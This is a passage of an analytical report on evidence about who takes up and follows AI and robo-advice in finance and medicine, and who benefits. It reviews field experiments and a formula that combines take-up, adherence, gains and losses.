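# Who Follows AI Advice and Who Benefits from It: Evidence from Finance and Medicine

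## The question, the terms and a formula for benefit

People now ask software how to invest a pension, which debt to pay off first and whether a symptom needs a doctor. This report deals mainly with two kinds of system. A robo-adviser is software that recommends or manages a portfolio or repayment plan, using fixed rules or a model. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to produce text, the kind behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of a chatbot at a Chinese hospital, cites OpenAI's report that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. In most of these exchanges the person still makes the decision, so economists, psychologists and medical researchers have begun to study who asks for such advice, who acts on it and who ends up better off.

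*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that advice, whether accurate or not, affects outcomes only as far as people act on it. An assistant that is right nine times in ten can therefore do little good if the people who act on its answers would have chosen well anyway. It can do harm if the people who act on its wrong answers are those whom a mistake would ruin.

How worrying this is depends on three claims, any of which could be false. The need claim is that people whose own choices are worst follow correct advice least. It goes back to a German brokerage study, *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012), which found that the investors who most needed advice were the least likely to obtain it. The confidence claim is that people who are sure of themselves ignore advice, whether or not they have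 reason to be sure. The vulnerability claim is that the people a wrong choice would hurt most follow advice too readily, including bad advice.

These claims are hard to reconcile, because someone with little financial knowledge and no savings is both needy and vulnerable, and can't both follow advice the least and follow it too much. Early evidence also counts against the need claim. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI help, reports that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely on AI more heavily, especially as the task gets harder. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, strong teams tended to reject good advice and weak teams tended to accept bad advice, which fits the confidence claim but not the need claim. But 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used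 novices, many of them crowd workers doing tasks that had no consequences for them. Results from such tasks, or from quiz questions, are weak evidence of how people treat advice when their pensions are at stake.

### What people do with advice

Take-up is whether a person offered advice asks for it or accepts the service, and it varies widely. At the Chinese hospital, 17.1% of the patients with access to the chatbot used it before their appointment. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment with an optional assistant, 84% of participants used it (81% of the less educated and 86% of the more educated). The experimenters had encouraged people to use the assistant on a task they already had to do, which probably explains much of the difference. It also matters who takes up the offer. The hospital patients who used the chatbot were more often young,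 male, employed and on a first visit. If need rises with age and illness, most of this pattern suggests that patients with greater need were less likely to use it, though first-time visitors may well have the most to ask.

Adherence is how far a person acts on advice they have received, and it can be partial. Choi and colleagues had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, showed them a portfolio recommended by an LLM, and let them revise their choices. Adherence in that study was the distance each person moved towards the recommendation. Override means receiving a recommendation and deciding otherwise.

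Pass-through is the share of a difference between two recommendations that shows up in people's final choices. The same experiment randomly assigned people to receive a recommendation for an aggressive or a conservative portfolio, and about 37% of the difference between the two reached their final allocations. Pass-through isolates influence better than adherence does, because adherence also counts people who may move towards the recommendation for their own reasons when they look at the figures again. Everyone in the experiment took that second look and only the recommendation differed, so pass-through excludes those changes. It measures only influence, so whether a high figure is good depends on the advice.

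Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right and better than one's own choice. Published rates of either need careful reading because researchers define the terms differently. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who ends up with the wrong answer after wrong advice has over-relied, even if they had the wrong answer to begin with. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a narrower definition from 2023, which counts only people who started with the right answer and abandoned it. Of the 22 experiments, ten use the traditional definition, ten use the narrower one, and two use a third scheme. The quiz study used the narrow definition and found that wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct, and that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from right advice. This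 report uses the broad definition of over-reliance from here on and counts the harm separately, because someone who was already wrong and follows wrong advice has over-relied but may have lost nothing by it.

### Need, confidence and vulnerability

Need is how much worse a person's unaided choice is than the correct one. Vulnerability is how badly a wrong choice would hurt them, for instance because they are ill, in debt or without savings. The two are easy to confuse because they often go together. But a rich man who picks terrible funds has great need and little vulnerability, while a retired bookkeeper who manages a tiny pension without mistakes is very vulnerable but has little need.

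Regulators already treat vulnerability as distinct from skill. *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm". These circumstances include poor health, life events such as new caring responsibilities, and low resilience to financial or emotional shocks. The guidance also treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk that includes every customer, so a study that sorts people into "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" simplifies that spectrum.

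Confidence is a person's opinion of their own judgement, and calibration is how well that confidence matches their ability. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed their original portfolio beat the recommended one on both return and risk. That was true of 3% (or 6%, under a different assumption about how the products' returns move together).

Need and confidence also have separate effects on how much people benefit. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, a controlled experiment, found that AI help improved performance more for people of low ability and, among people of equal ability, more for those with accurate beliefs about themselves. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found the same two patterns in data on 68 radiologists. Two equally weak performers therefore have the same need, but the one who recognizes the weakness should be expected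 to benefit more from an assistant. Any study that reports only how people in need responded has averaged over those who know they are weak and those who don't.

### The offer and the people who use it

Researchers can validly report what advice achieved in two ways. The effect of the offer, which statisticians call intention to treat, is the average result for everyone offered advice, whether or not they used it. The effect on users, or treatment on the treated, is the average result for those who took the advice because it was offered.

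The hospital trial gives both. Across more than 10,000 outpatient visits, the researchers decided at random which patients would have access to the chatbot. Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of about 87%. Only 17.1% of those patients used it, however. If the chatbot can change a visit only when the patient uses it, the whole 4.6 points must come from that 17.1%, and 4.6 divided by 0.171 is about 27 points. The same division turns a rise of 2.7 points in diagnostic testing into one of about 16. (Chen and colleagues leave open whether fewer prescriptions and more tests made patients better off.)

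A hospital manager deciding whether to install the chatbot needs the 4.6, while a patient deciding whether to use it needs something nearer the 27, provided that the patient resembles those who chose to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the effect of the offer as the main analysis and an estimate for users as a check on it. The division is valid only if the offer has no effect on people who do not use the chatbot. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment with customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, raises the possibility that access to an assistant affects agents even when they do not use its suggestions.

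Simply comparing people who followed advice with people who did not can give a wrong measure of how much the advice helped. The best-known example comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial that began in the 1960s. Its placebo group consisted of 2,787 men who had survived a heart attack. Those who took their placebo faithfully were more likely to be alive five years later than those who did not, by 10.9 percentage points. Since the placebo contained no drug, men who take pills as instructed evidently differ in other ways that are related to survival. Statistical adjustment failed to remove the gap in 1980. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) largely removed it, with estimates running from −0.7 to 4.5 points and none clearly different from zero. This was possible because the trial had recorded 39 characteristics of each man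 at the outset and rechecked most of them every four months. Few companies have such detailed records on the people who use their chatbots.

A workplace wellness programme is another example, and in this case there is a randomised comparison to check against. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, reports that 7.2% of participants left their jobs, against 15.4% of non-participants, which looks like a large benefit. The gap between the randomised groups was much smaller, at 10.8% against 12%.

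The bias can also run the other way and make a helpful tool look useless. At Alibaba, the researchers worried that this would happen if they compared users with non-users, because the agents with the best customer ratings might use the assistant least. J-PAL's *Data analysis*, a guide to randomised evaluations, notes that people who accept a treatment are often more likely to benefit than people who refuse it, so the effect on users typically overstates what everyone would gain. If the need claim is right, the effect on users of advice instead understates what everyone could gain, because the people who don't use it have the most to gain.

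### A formula for benefit

For a group of similar users, the argument so far fits on one line:

benefit = take-up × [a·c·G − (1 − a)·w·L]

a is the share of answers that are right, c is the rate at which people follow right answers, and w is the rate at which they follow wrong ones. G is the gain from following a right answer instead of the user's own choice, and L is the loss from following a wrong one. The bracket gives the effect on users per answer, and multiplying it by take-up gives the effect of offering the advice. Need affects G, vulnerability mainly affects L, and confidence affects c and w. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) already counted adherence in the value of advice, using a model in which a machine takes into account the probability that a person will follow its advice and sometimes withholds it.

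An answer that nobody follows does not change the total. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, explains why gains and losses should be treated separately. A health worker who rejects a correct answer relies on her training, supervisors and peers, as she would have without the chatbot. If she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give the wrong dose.

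When people can tell good advice from bad, c is well above w. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found the two about equal when 123 students discussed reasoning questions with an LLM instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. On the last question, chosen because the student was unsure of it, students adopted the LLM's answer 76% of the time when it was true (c) and 82% of the time when it was false (w), a difference that could easily be chance. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after. An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend false answers, so people may well adopt its wrong answers less often than 82% of the time.

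The confidence claim treats confidence as an obstacle to good advice. In these experiments, students who began more confident were harder to persuade, and each extra ten points of initial confidence lowered the odds of persuasion by about 11%. Yet across the four experiments that Jones and colleagues ran, true answers persuaded people more than false ones only when people were already very confident.

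The formula describes one group at a time. Averaging over a mixed population needs an identity from elementary statistics:

average of (c × G) = average c × average G + covariance of c and G

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. When it is negative, the people with the most to gain from right answers tend to follow them least, and the population gains less than its average following rate and average potential gain would suggest. This is the need claim. The vulnerability claim is that the covariance between w and L is positive, meaning that the people whom wrong answers hurt most tend to be the most likely to follow them.

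Three invented users show how much this can matter. All of them use the assistant, and 90% of its answers are right.

| User | G | L | c | w | Expected gain | Expected loss | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident expert | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Confident novice | 200 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36 | 2 | 34 |
| Deferential novice with no savings | 200 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 171 | 95 | 76 |

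The expert benefits little because the expert has little to gain. The confident novice has ten times as much to gain but forgoes most of it by following only 20% of answers. Following 95% would raise the benefit from 34 to about 162. With only these two users, the average following rate is 0.35 and the average potential gain is 110, which multiply to 38.5. The average of c × G is 25, so the covariance is −13.5. Adding the deferential novice raises the covariance to +3. Whether the need claim holds for a population can thus depend on its mix of confident and deferential novices.

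The deferential novice does best of the three, and also bears 95 of the 98 units of expected loss. The average loss from a wrong answer is 327 per user. Multiplying average w (about 0.42) by average L (400) would understate it as 167.

Suppose that the deferential novice's answers are right only 80% of the time, perhaps because the questions are harder or the descriptions vaguer. The novice's benefit falls from 76 to −38, and the average for the three users falls from about 39 to about 1. Accuracy over the whole group falls from 90% to just under 87%, a change that would be overlooked in many evaluations. Because the average benefit is still positive, even a trial that measured benefit directly could report a small gain while one user in three was losing heavily. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to plan subgroup analyses in advance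 because average effects can hide harm to some groups.

Each user also has a break-even accuracy, the value of a at which gains and losses cancel. It is 50% for the expert, 33% for the confident novice and 83% for the deferential novice. General scepticism would not lower the deferential novice's break-even accuracy, because this novice follows right and wrong answers at the same rate. At 80% accuracy, following half as many of both would only halve the loss, from −38 to −19. Catching some of the mistakes would help more. If the novice still followed 95% of the right answers but only 76% of the wrong ones, they would break even at 80% accuracy.

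## Field experiments that offered advice to bank and brokerage customers

### Free portfolio advice from a German brokerage

In May 2009 one of Germany's largest brokerages began offering free portfolio advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. This experiment is the source of the claim that the investors who most need advice are the least likely to obtain it. Clients often have reason to suspect that an adviser is selling whatever pays the best commission, so the brokerage charged no fees or commissions. Bhattacharya and colleagues recorded what customers did with the advice.

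A commercial portfolio optimiser computed the recommendations. Such programs search for the mix of assets with the highest expected return at a given level of risk, using estimates of each asset's return, its volatility and how closely it moves with the others. *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*, LeCompte's summary of the researchers' 2010 working paper, reports that the advice took account of each customer's risk tolerance, wealth and investment horizon. Customers received it in writing and in conversation. A conventional program did the calculation and human advisers dealt with the customers, so this was not AI advice. It is still a useful comparison with AI advice because the recommendations were good and customers who ignored them missed out on a benefit.

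The customers' own portfolios had plenty of room for improvement. *Good Financial Advice* (2011), the researchers' own short account, reports that German stocks made up 52% of the original portfolios and 31% of the recommended ones, which also held far more index funds. According to LeCompte, the recommended portfolios returned 24.8% in the months after the offer, with a standard deviation of 9.6%, compared with 21.2% and 15.0% for customers' existing portfolios. The returns mean little because markets were recovering from the 2008 crash. The fall in volatility, by more than a third, is better evidence because spreading money more widely reduces risk in most years.

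The brokerage e-mailed the offer to all 8,195 customers and phoned those who had not replied, but only 385 (4.7%) accepted. Those who accepted were more likely to be male, and tended to be older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated and to have been with the brokerage for longer.

Both accounts of the experiment agree that the neediest customers were the least likely to accept advice, but this finding depends on how the researchers measured need, which the accounts describe differently. *Good Financial Advice* describes the neediest as those with the worst past performance. Hackethal and Inderst (2012), in *How to Make the Market for Financial Advice Work*, describe them as those whose portfolio structure and trading behaviour suggested the greatest need. Their description is closer to need as defined earlier, because past returns are partly luck. Judged by returns, someone who put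 everything into one share that happened to rise would look as if they needed no help. The researchers also judged sophistication partly by high and steady past returns, so the findings that sophisticated customers accepted and needy ones declined are to some extent the same observation. The timing may have mattered too. LeCompte points out that the offer came just after heavy losses, when investors may have had unusually little faith in brokers, and those with the worst records may have had the least.

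### What the 385 did with their recommendations

The researchers measured adherence by comparing each customer's later trades with the recommended ones. Most customers followed none of the advice. More than a third traded against it, buying securities that the optimiser had not recommended and selling ones that it had recommended keeping. *Financial Advice and Retail Investors* (2015), a set of slides by Hackethal and Inderst, shows 220 of about 400 participants at a stage labelled "implementation". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most customers followed none of the advice, unless the label means something looser than following it.

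Effort may explain the low adherence, since following the advice in full meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio. But these customers already turned over 70% of their portfolios every year, so they were hardly averse to trading. Hackethal and Inderst suggest overconfidence, distrust, and an inability to judge the advice's worth as other reasons. They have some evidence for the last from another German brokerage, where about 14,000 customers had stated how much risk they wanted. Those who asked for very low risk held portfolios about as volatile as those who asked for very high risk. Like most German retail institutions at the time, that brokerage did not report past risk or return to its customers. They could not easily discover the mismatch, and investors who can't see that their portfolio is poor have little reason to replace most of it.

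The researchers measured efficiency by the share of a portfolio's risk that is unsystematic, meaning it is specific to particular companies and can be removed by diversification. Customers who followed the advice improved on this measure. Those who accepted the offer but did not follow the advice would have improved even more if they had. In the formula's terms, c and G covaried negatively even among the 5% who accepted, as the need claim predicts. Wealthier customers were more likely to accept the offer, but among those who accepted, customers with smaller portfolios were more likely to follow the advice.

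Not all of these findings are experimental. Because the brokerage's active customers were sampled at random, 4.7% is a fair estimate of take-up among them at that time, but customers chose for themselves whether to accept the advice and whether to follow it. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed after the offer, not their levels. This removes the effect of fixed differences such as education. It can't remove the effect of a change in motivation, such as a decision to tidy up one's finances that led a customer both to accept the advice and to diversify. Much the same problem arose with the patients who took their placebo faithfully in the heart-disease trial. The finding that non-followers had more to gain is less exposed to this problem, because it is based on comparing each customer's actual portfolio with the one recommended to that customer.

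Low take-up alone would have kept the offer's effect small. Even if all 385 customers who took up the offer had followed their recommendations completely, and each had cut the standard deviation by the average 5.4 points, the average standard deviation among everyone offered advice would have fallen by only a quarter of a point.

Other evidence from Germany suggests that less knowledgeable investors follow advice once they have an adviser. Hackethal and Inderst cite a study of a large German bank whose less knowledgeable advised clients relied on their advisers more than the most skilled clients did. Clients who relied heavily on their adviser also had over 20% higher turnover, which earned the bank more. The brokerage's customers had no such relationship with the advisers who phoned them, so the need claim may describe who accepts an offer of advice, while the vulnerability claim describes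 who follows an adviser they already have.

Trust is a likely explanation for the difference, and a later study by some of the same researchers supports it. *Same bank, same clients but different pricing* (Meyer, Loos and colleagues) examined a bank that let brokerage clients pay a flat fee for trading mutual funds. Only 1.26% switched. Among clients who already had an adviser, those who switched then sought and followed more advice, and their portfolios became more efficient. The advice had not changed, according to the SAFE Finance Blog, but in a survey clients rated it as better and trusted their adviser more. However, these clients chose the fee themselves and may already have intended to use their adviser more. The 2009 offer also shows that removing commissions is not enough by itself.

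### A banker's name on AI advice

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used random assignment to test whether the apparent source of identical advice affects how much people follow it. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The advice actually came from a neural network, which the researchers trained on about 1.06 million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform. The network estimated the chance of default from seven facts, such as the interest rate, the purpose of the loan and the borrower's income. On loans it had not seen before, it was right 73% of the time. The system recommended investing whenever the expected payoff from investing was higher than from keeping the money, and it sorted each loan into one of seven risk classes.

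Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, first alone and again after seeing the AI's risk class. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would think about the risk rather than copy the answer. The bankers could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation. Seeing the risk class raised their agreement with the AI's recommendations from about 58% to 70%. Their final recommendations were on average three percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

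From October to November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 visitors at two branches. The researchers excluded seven who gave the same answer throughout, leaving 130 for the analysis. Each customer considered the same ten loans and had 100 euros per loan to invest or keep. They made all ten decisions alone, then saw the advice and decided again. At least one in ten participants would be paid according to one of their decisions, drawn at random. The experimenters provided the money, so customers did not risk their own savings.

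Customers saw one of three descriptions of the adviser, assigned at random:

- an AI (45 customers);
- a bank manager who had worked with an AI and had the final say (42 customers);
- a bank manager, with no mention of AI (43 customers).

Both groups that were told about a manager received the same recommendations. The recommendation for each loan was the bankers' most common verdict after they had seen the AI's risk class. No group received purely human advice.

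Yang and colleagues measured adherence as the share of final decisions that matched the recommendation, accounting for whether the customer already agreed with it. Adherence was 15.5 percentage points higher for advice from a manager working with AI than for advice from AI alone. Mentioning the AI alongside the manager made no clear difference to adherence.

On four of the ten loans, the AI and the bankers had given the same advice. In the raw figures for these loans, customers who believed the advice came from an AI agreed with it 68.9% of the time before they saw it and 68.3% afterwards. Among customers who believed it came from a manager working with AI, agreement rose from 65.5% to 79.2%.

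The 15.5-point estimate of the effect of the banker's name comes entirely from those four loans. The estimate adjusts for each combination of loan and advice, and on the other six loans the two groups saw different advice, so the adjustment absorbs any difference between them. The advice on all four loans was right. It recommended investing in two loans that the borrowers repaid and avoiding two that defaulted.

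Adherence rose by 21.3 points for the two riskier loans, which defaulted, and by 9.4 points for the two safer ones, which were repaid, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. We cannot tell from these data alone whether the banker's name helps more when a loan is risky or when the advice is to keep one's money.

Yang and colleagues also report a 44.92% gain in payoffs for customers who received the manager-and-AI advice, compared with AI alone. That figure comes from the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives very heavy weight to losing the whole stake. Ending with 100 euros instead of nothing adds 4.6 on that scale, whereas ending with 231 instead of 100 adds only 0.8. In euros, having 15.5 more customers in every hundred follow the advice on those four loans adds about 9 euros per 100-euro stake, a real gain but far below 45%.

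The experiment does not show that customers as a whole gained from the advice, only that on four loans with correct advice they did better when a banker's name was on it. Over all ten loans and all three groups, the average payoff fell from 115 euros before the advice to 111 after it. Under the experiment's payoff rule, a customer who always followed the AI would have averaged about 107 euros, and one who always followed the bankers' version about 111. Each source was right on seven loans out of ten, but both advised against a loan that would have turned 100 euros into 231. That may have been bad luck, since the AI had put the loan's chance of default at 80% or more, and ten loans are too few to judge an adviser by. The customers' payoffs also varied less after the advice, which a cautious investor might value.

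### Does a banker reassure people or signal quality?

Yang and colleagues argue that the banker's involvement makes people more comfortable following the advice without persuading them that it is more accurate. The field experiment could not settle this, partly because the adviser was not the only difference between the descriptions customers read. Both banker groups read that the manager's commission structure ensured advice in their financial interest, while the AI group read nothing comparable. Some of the 15.5 points may therefore reflect a belief that the manager had good reason to be careful.

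An online experiment in 2024 removed most of these differences. The 87 participants in the analysis all saw the same recommendations, with adviser descriptions of similar length, and all learned that the advice was correct about 70% of the time. Attributing the advice to a banker working with AI still raised adherence by 7.1 points. That is less than half the effect in the branches, but the samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance. Before learning the 70% figure, participants had expected a banker with AI to be right 76% of the time and AI alone 69%. Adjusting for those expectations barely changed the result. This is fairly good evidence that the effect was not mainly due to participants believing that a banker with AI was more accurate.

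The evidence for reassurance is weaker. The banker's name increased what the researchers called emotional trust, or how comfortable and content people felt relying on the adviser, but only among participants who had been unsure of their own decisions. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the effect on adherence only from 7.1 points to 5.9, leaving most of it unexplained. Participants also answered the trust questions after making their final decisions, so some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice. The rival explanation, trust in the adviser's competence, was poorly tested because answers to the three questions meant to measure it were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped one question.

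The banker's name raised adherence by 10.6 points among the less certain half of participants and by 2.0 points, indistinguishable from zero, among the more certain half. Human sign-off therefore seems to make people who already doubt themselves more likely to follow advice, but to have little effect on people who ignore good advice out of confidence.

If the banker's name works by reassuring customers, it should make them more likely to follow wrong advice as well as right advice, because feeling comfortable doesn't help them tell the two apart. In the formula, both c and w would rise. Suppose each rises by 15.5 points and 70% of the advice is right. The benefit per answer then changes by 0.155 × (0.7G − 0.3L), which is positive only if L is less than about 2.3 times G. For the novice without savings, whose L was five times G, adding the banker's name would reduce the benefit. This is an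 inference, because the field estimate covers only correct advice and the online result averages over right and wrong recommendations. Yang and colleagues warn that human involvement could lead customers to over-rely on poor advice.

The danger is greater because people usually defend human oversight as a way of catching mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. At the savings bank, oversight by experienced and paid bankers made customers more willing to follow the advice but left its accuracy roughly unchanged. A manager who approved every recommendation without reading it might reassure customers just as well, since they see only the name. A bank that adds human sign-off should therefore check whether its staff correct errors before counting higher adherence as a benefit.

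### Losing people before and after they ask

The savings bank experiment provides no evidence on take-up, because everyone in it had come to a branch, agreed to take part and received the advice. People who still visited a branch in 2021 may also have been unusually fond of dealing with bankers. At the brokerage, by contrast, 95% of customers dropped out before they had any advice to follow, and most of the rest dropped out afterwards.

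Measures that get more customers to follow advice may do little to get more of them to take up the offer of it, and vice versa. If a reassuring name had persuaded another 15.5% of the brokerage's 385 advised customers to follow their recommendations, about 60 more people would have done so. Doubling take-up would have added 385 advised customers, and if only three in ten of them had followed the advice, that would have been about 115 more people. These additional customers might also have had more to gain, given who had declined the offer.

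Even the 60 may be too high. Most of the brokerage's customers followed none of the advice, even though they already had human advisers. Perhaps a human presence can sway a decision about 100 euros of somebody else's money but can't persuade people to replace three-quarters of their own portfolio. Records from French savings plans show how many people accept a robo-adviser for their own savings.

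## Records of investors who were offered robo-advice

By November 2018, about 8,000 French companies had offered their staff a robo-adviser for their workplace savings. Of the 646,884 employees who received the offer, 189,918 (29%) signed an agreement to begin the procedure, and 14,635 (2.3%) subscribed. *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) uses account records from January 2016 to June 2021 to study whether the robo-adviser narrowed the gaps between investors.

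These employees receive money from their employer each year and divide it among a menu of funds. Before August 2017 nobody advised them. Now they answer questions about their attitude to risk, their financial knowledge and how long they plan to invest, and the robot proposes a new division of their money among the same funds. If they accept, the robot makes the trades, which they can reverse immediately. If a portfolio later drifts too far from its target, the robot e-mails the investor, who decides whether to act. Half of the employees had less than 12,918 euros in the plan, so the records include many small savers who rarely appear in brokerage data.

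More than nine in ten of those who began the procedure did not subscribe. Employees pay for the service themselves, which may have put some off. Some also declined after seeing the robot's proposal, so the figure reflects override of the advice as well as low take-up.

### Who subscribed in France

Among people who began, women and investors with larger accounts were less likely to subscribe. Bianchi and Brière studied all the subscribers but only 20,000 of the 175,342 people who dropped out, so take-up is far higher in their sample than in reality. The third column of the table approximately corrects for this. "Poorer" and "richer" refer to accounts of 845 and 16,800 euros, the 25th and 75th percentiles. People with small accounts aren't necessarily poor, since they may have joined the company recently.

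| Group | Take-up in the sample | Take-up among all who began | Rise in subscribers' annual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 37% | 6.3% | 1.97 points |
| Men | 42% | 7.6% | 2.86 points |
| Richer | 35% | 5.8% | 2.03 points |
| Poorer | 45% | 8.5% | 3.45 points |

Before subscribing, women earned slightly more than men (1.90% a year against 1.86%). Bianchi and Brière multiply each group's take-up by its gain and conclude that the robot raised men's returns by 0.48 percentage points more than women's, creating a gender gap. That calculation uses the take-up in their sample, where two in five people subscribe. With the corrected rates, the difference is about 0.09 points among people who began the procedure, and about 0.03 points among everyone who received the offer, if men and women were equally likely to begin. Their estimate that the robot cut the gap in returns between richer and poorer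 investors by 37% also shrinks, to about 2%.

About three-quarters of the gender gap arose because women who subscribed gained less than men who did, and a quarter because women were less likely to subscribe. The robot advised women to hold about 6 percentage points less in shares than men, mainly because they reported less tolerance for risk. Women and men had held similar amounts in shares before the robot was introduced. Bianchi and Brière suggest that women's scores may reflect low confidence in answering questions about finance. If so, low confidence made the advice itself more cautious, an effect the confidence claim omits. Women were also warier of proposals to hold more shares. The difference between men's and women's take-up in the sample was about 2 percentage points when the robot proposed no increase in shares and 4.5 points when it proposed one.

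### Who gained most in France

Subscribers whose earlier returns had been low gained most after subscribing. Annual returns rose by 5.95 percentage points for those at the 25th percentile, who had been earning 0.2%, and by 1.17 points for those at the 75th, who had been earning 8.7%. The gap between them shrank by more than half. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the need claim.

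Luck probably accounts for part of it. Bianchi and Brière measured earlier returns over less than a year, and people who do unusually badly one year tend to do better the next, whatever they change (regression to the mean). The analysis controls for how the average investor's returns moved each month, but not for how other low earners recovered without the robot. Across the whole sample, in which more than half of investors never subscribed, returns also rose most for the lowest-earning quarter and fell for the highest-earning quarter.

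The evidence on subscribers' portfolios is stronger. Those with no money in shares moved 13.5% of their portfolio into them, while those who already had 22.5% in shares added only 1.3 percentage points. Almost all of the increase happened when they accepted the robot's proposal, as one would expect if the robot caused it.

Bianchi and Brière also divided the gains between the first reallocation and later rebalancing, the trades that bring a portfolio back towards its target. They compared subscribers with 1,295 people who had dropped out but whose share holdings were already within five points of what the robot would have proposed. The first reallocation would have changed little for these people, so any advantage subscribers had over them should come from rebalancing. By this method, rebalancing accounts for 76% of the gain among investors with low earlier returns and 12% among those with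 high earlier returns, although the published coefficients imply slightly less than zero for the second group.

That leaves about 1.4 points for the first reallocation in both groups, which is odd. Low earners tended to have few shares, and the robot changed the portfolios of people with few shares much more, so the first reallocation should have helped low earners more. Regression to the mean could explain the result, because this method would count it as rebalancing. The comparison by account size is less affected by this problem. In that comparison, rebalancing explains 60% of the gain for poorer investors and 28% for richer ones.

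*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) gives more direct evidence that the robot changed how people rebalanced. It compares subscribers who received an alert with people who had dropped out but would otherwise have received one. An alert brought the proportion held in shares 4.6 percentage points closer to its target, when the average distance was 6.2 points. Adherence was therefore high among the few who had subscribed.

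### Why higher returns may not be a better outcome

Shares earn more than cash on average, but they can also lose far more. A robot that moves people from cash into shares will raise their returns whenever the market rises, whether or not the new portfolio suits them. The 2026 study does not adjust returns for risk, so a gain of 5.95 points does not by itself show that anyone is better off. French employees usually can't withdraw this money for five years or until they retire, which makes shares a reasonable choice for many of them. Someone about to retire could still be worse off with a higher expected return if it came with a real chance of a large loss.

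Bianchi and Brière (2024) tested whether the gains came from a lucky market. Subscribers' returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points a year after fees. Expected returns, estimated from the portfolios' exposure to standard sources of risk, rose by almost the same amount. This makes market luck a less likely explanation, but it also means that subscribers earned more by taking more risk, or by taking it at different times.

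A rise of 2.6 points is also surprisingly large, because subscribers raised the proportion of their money in shares by only 3 points on average. Even if shares had beaten everything else by 10 points a year, this shift would have added 0.3 points. The rest must come from which funds they held and when, or from differences between subscribers and the comparison group.

The Sharpe ratio, a common way to account for risk, divides a portfolio's return above that of a safe asset by the portfolio's volatility. Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, used it to study 55,202 customers of the US fund company Vanguard who had managed their own investments until they joined its robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. They were much wealthier than the French savers, with a median of $407,652 invested. The robo-adviser moved them into index funds and foreign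 assets and cut their cash from 19% of the portfolio to 2%.

Their expected returns fell slightly, from 3.22% to 3.03% above the safe rate. Volatility fell by more, from 9.29% to 7.82%, and the average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.329 to 0.382. The robot would seem to have made these customers slightly worse off if we looked only at returns.

Fees probably cancel much of that improvement. The robot cut average fund charges from 0.23% to 0.10% a year but added an advisory fee of 0.30% for all but the very largest accounts. Rossi and Utkus derived expected returns from each portfolio's sensitivity to a world share index, which leaves out fees. Subtracting fund charges and advisory fees from the average figures would remove roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

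The choice of measure can reverse which customers seem to benefit most. The 2024 article used expected returns from a model and found the largest improvements among customers who had held few shares. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020), an earlier draft of the study, found them among customers who had held many, based on the returns that customers actually earned. The later result is probably the better guide, because actual returns over a few months or years depend heavily on how the market happened to perform. Part of that result is nearly automatic, though, because someone who holds only cash has a Sharpe ratio near zero and is almost certain to improve.

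*Artificial Intelligence Alter Egos* (D'Hondt, De Winne and colleagues, 2020) used Belgian brokerage records from 2003 to 2012 to pair each investor with a simulated robot. The robot could hold cash or any share or exchange-traded fund that the investor had held in the previous two years. In the 2019 working paper, which covers 20,622 investors, simple robots did worse than the typical investor. The best robot, which used machine learning to predict returns, beat the investor it shadowed by a median of 3.37 points a year.

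That advantage came from the financial crisis, when the typical robot moved into cash and earned nothing while the typical investor lost 29% a year. Before the crisis, the typical investor earned 9.26% a year and the typical robot 4.17%, so a sample that ended in 2007 would have shown that investors were better off without the robot. Investors also did better than the robot after the crisis.

No one chose these robots, so self-selection can't distort the comparison. The median gain was 4.13 points for investors on low incomes and 2.76 for those on high incomes, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between very cautious investors (5.14) and less cautious ones (3.29) is more reliable. But the simulation assumes that every investor stayed with the robot throughout. Until the crash, the robot trailed investors' own choices by about five points a year, and many real customers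 would presumably have left.

### Separating the robot's effect from its users' plans

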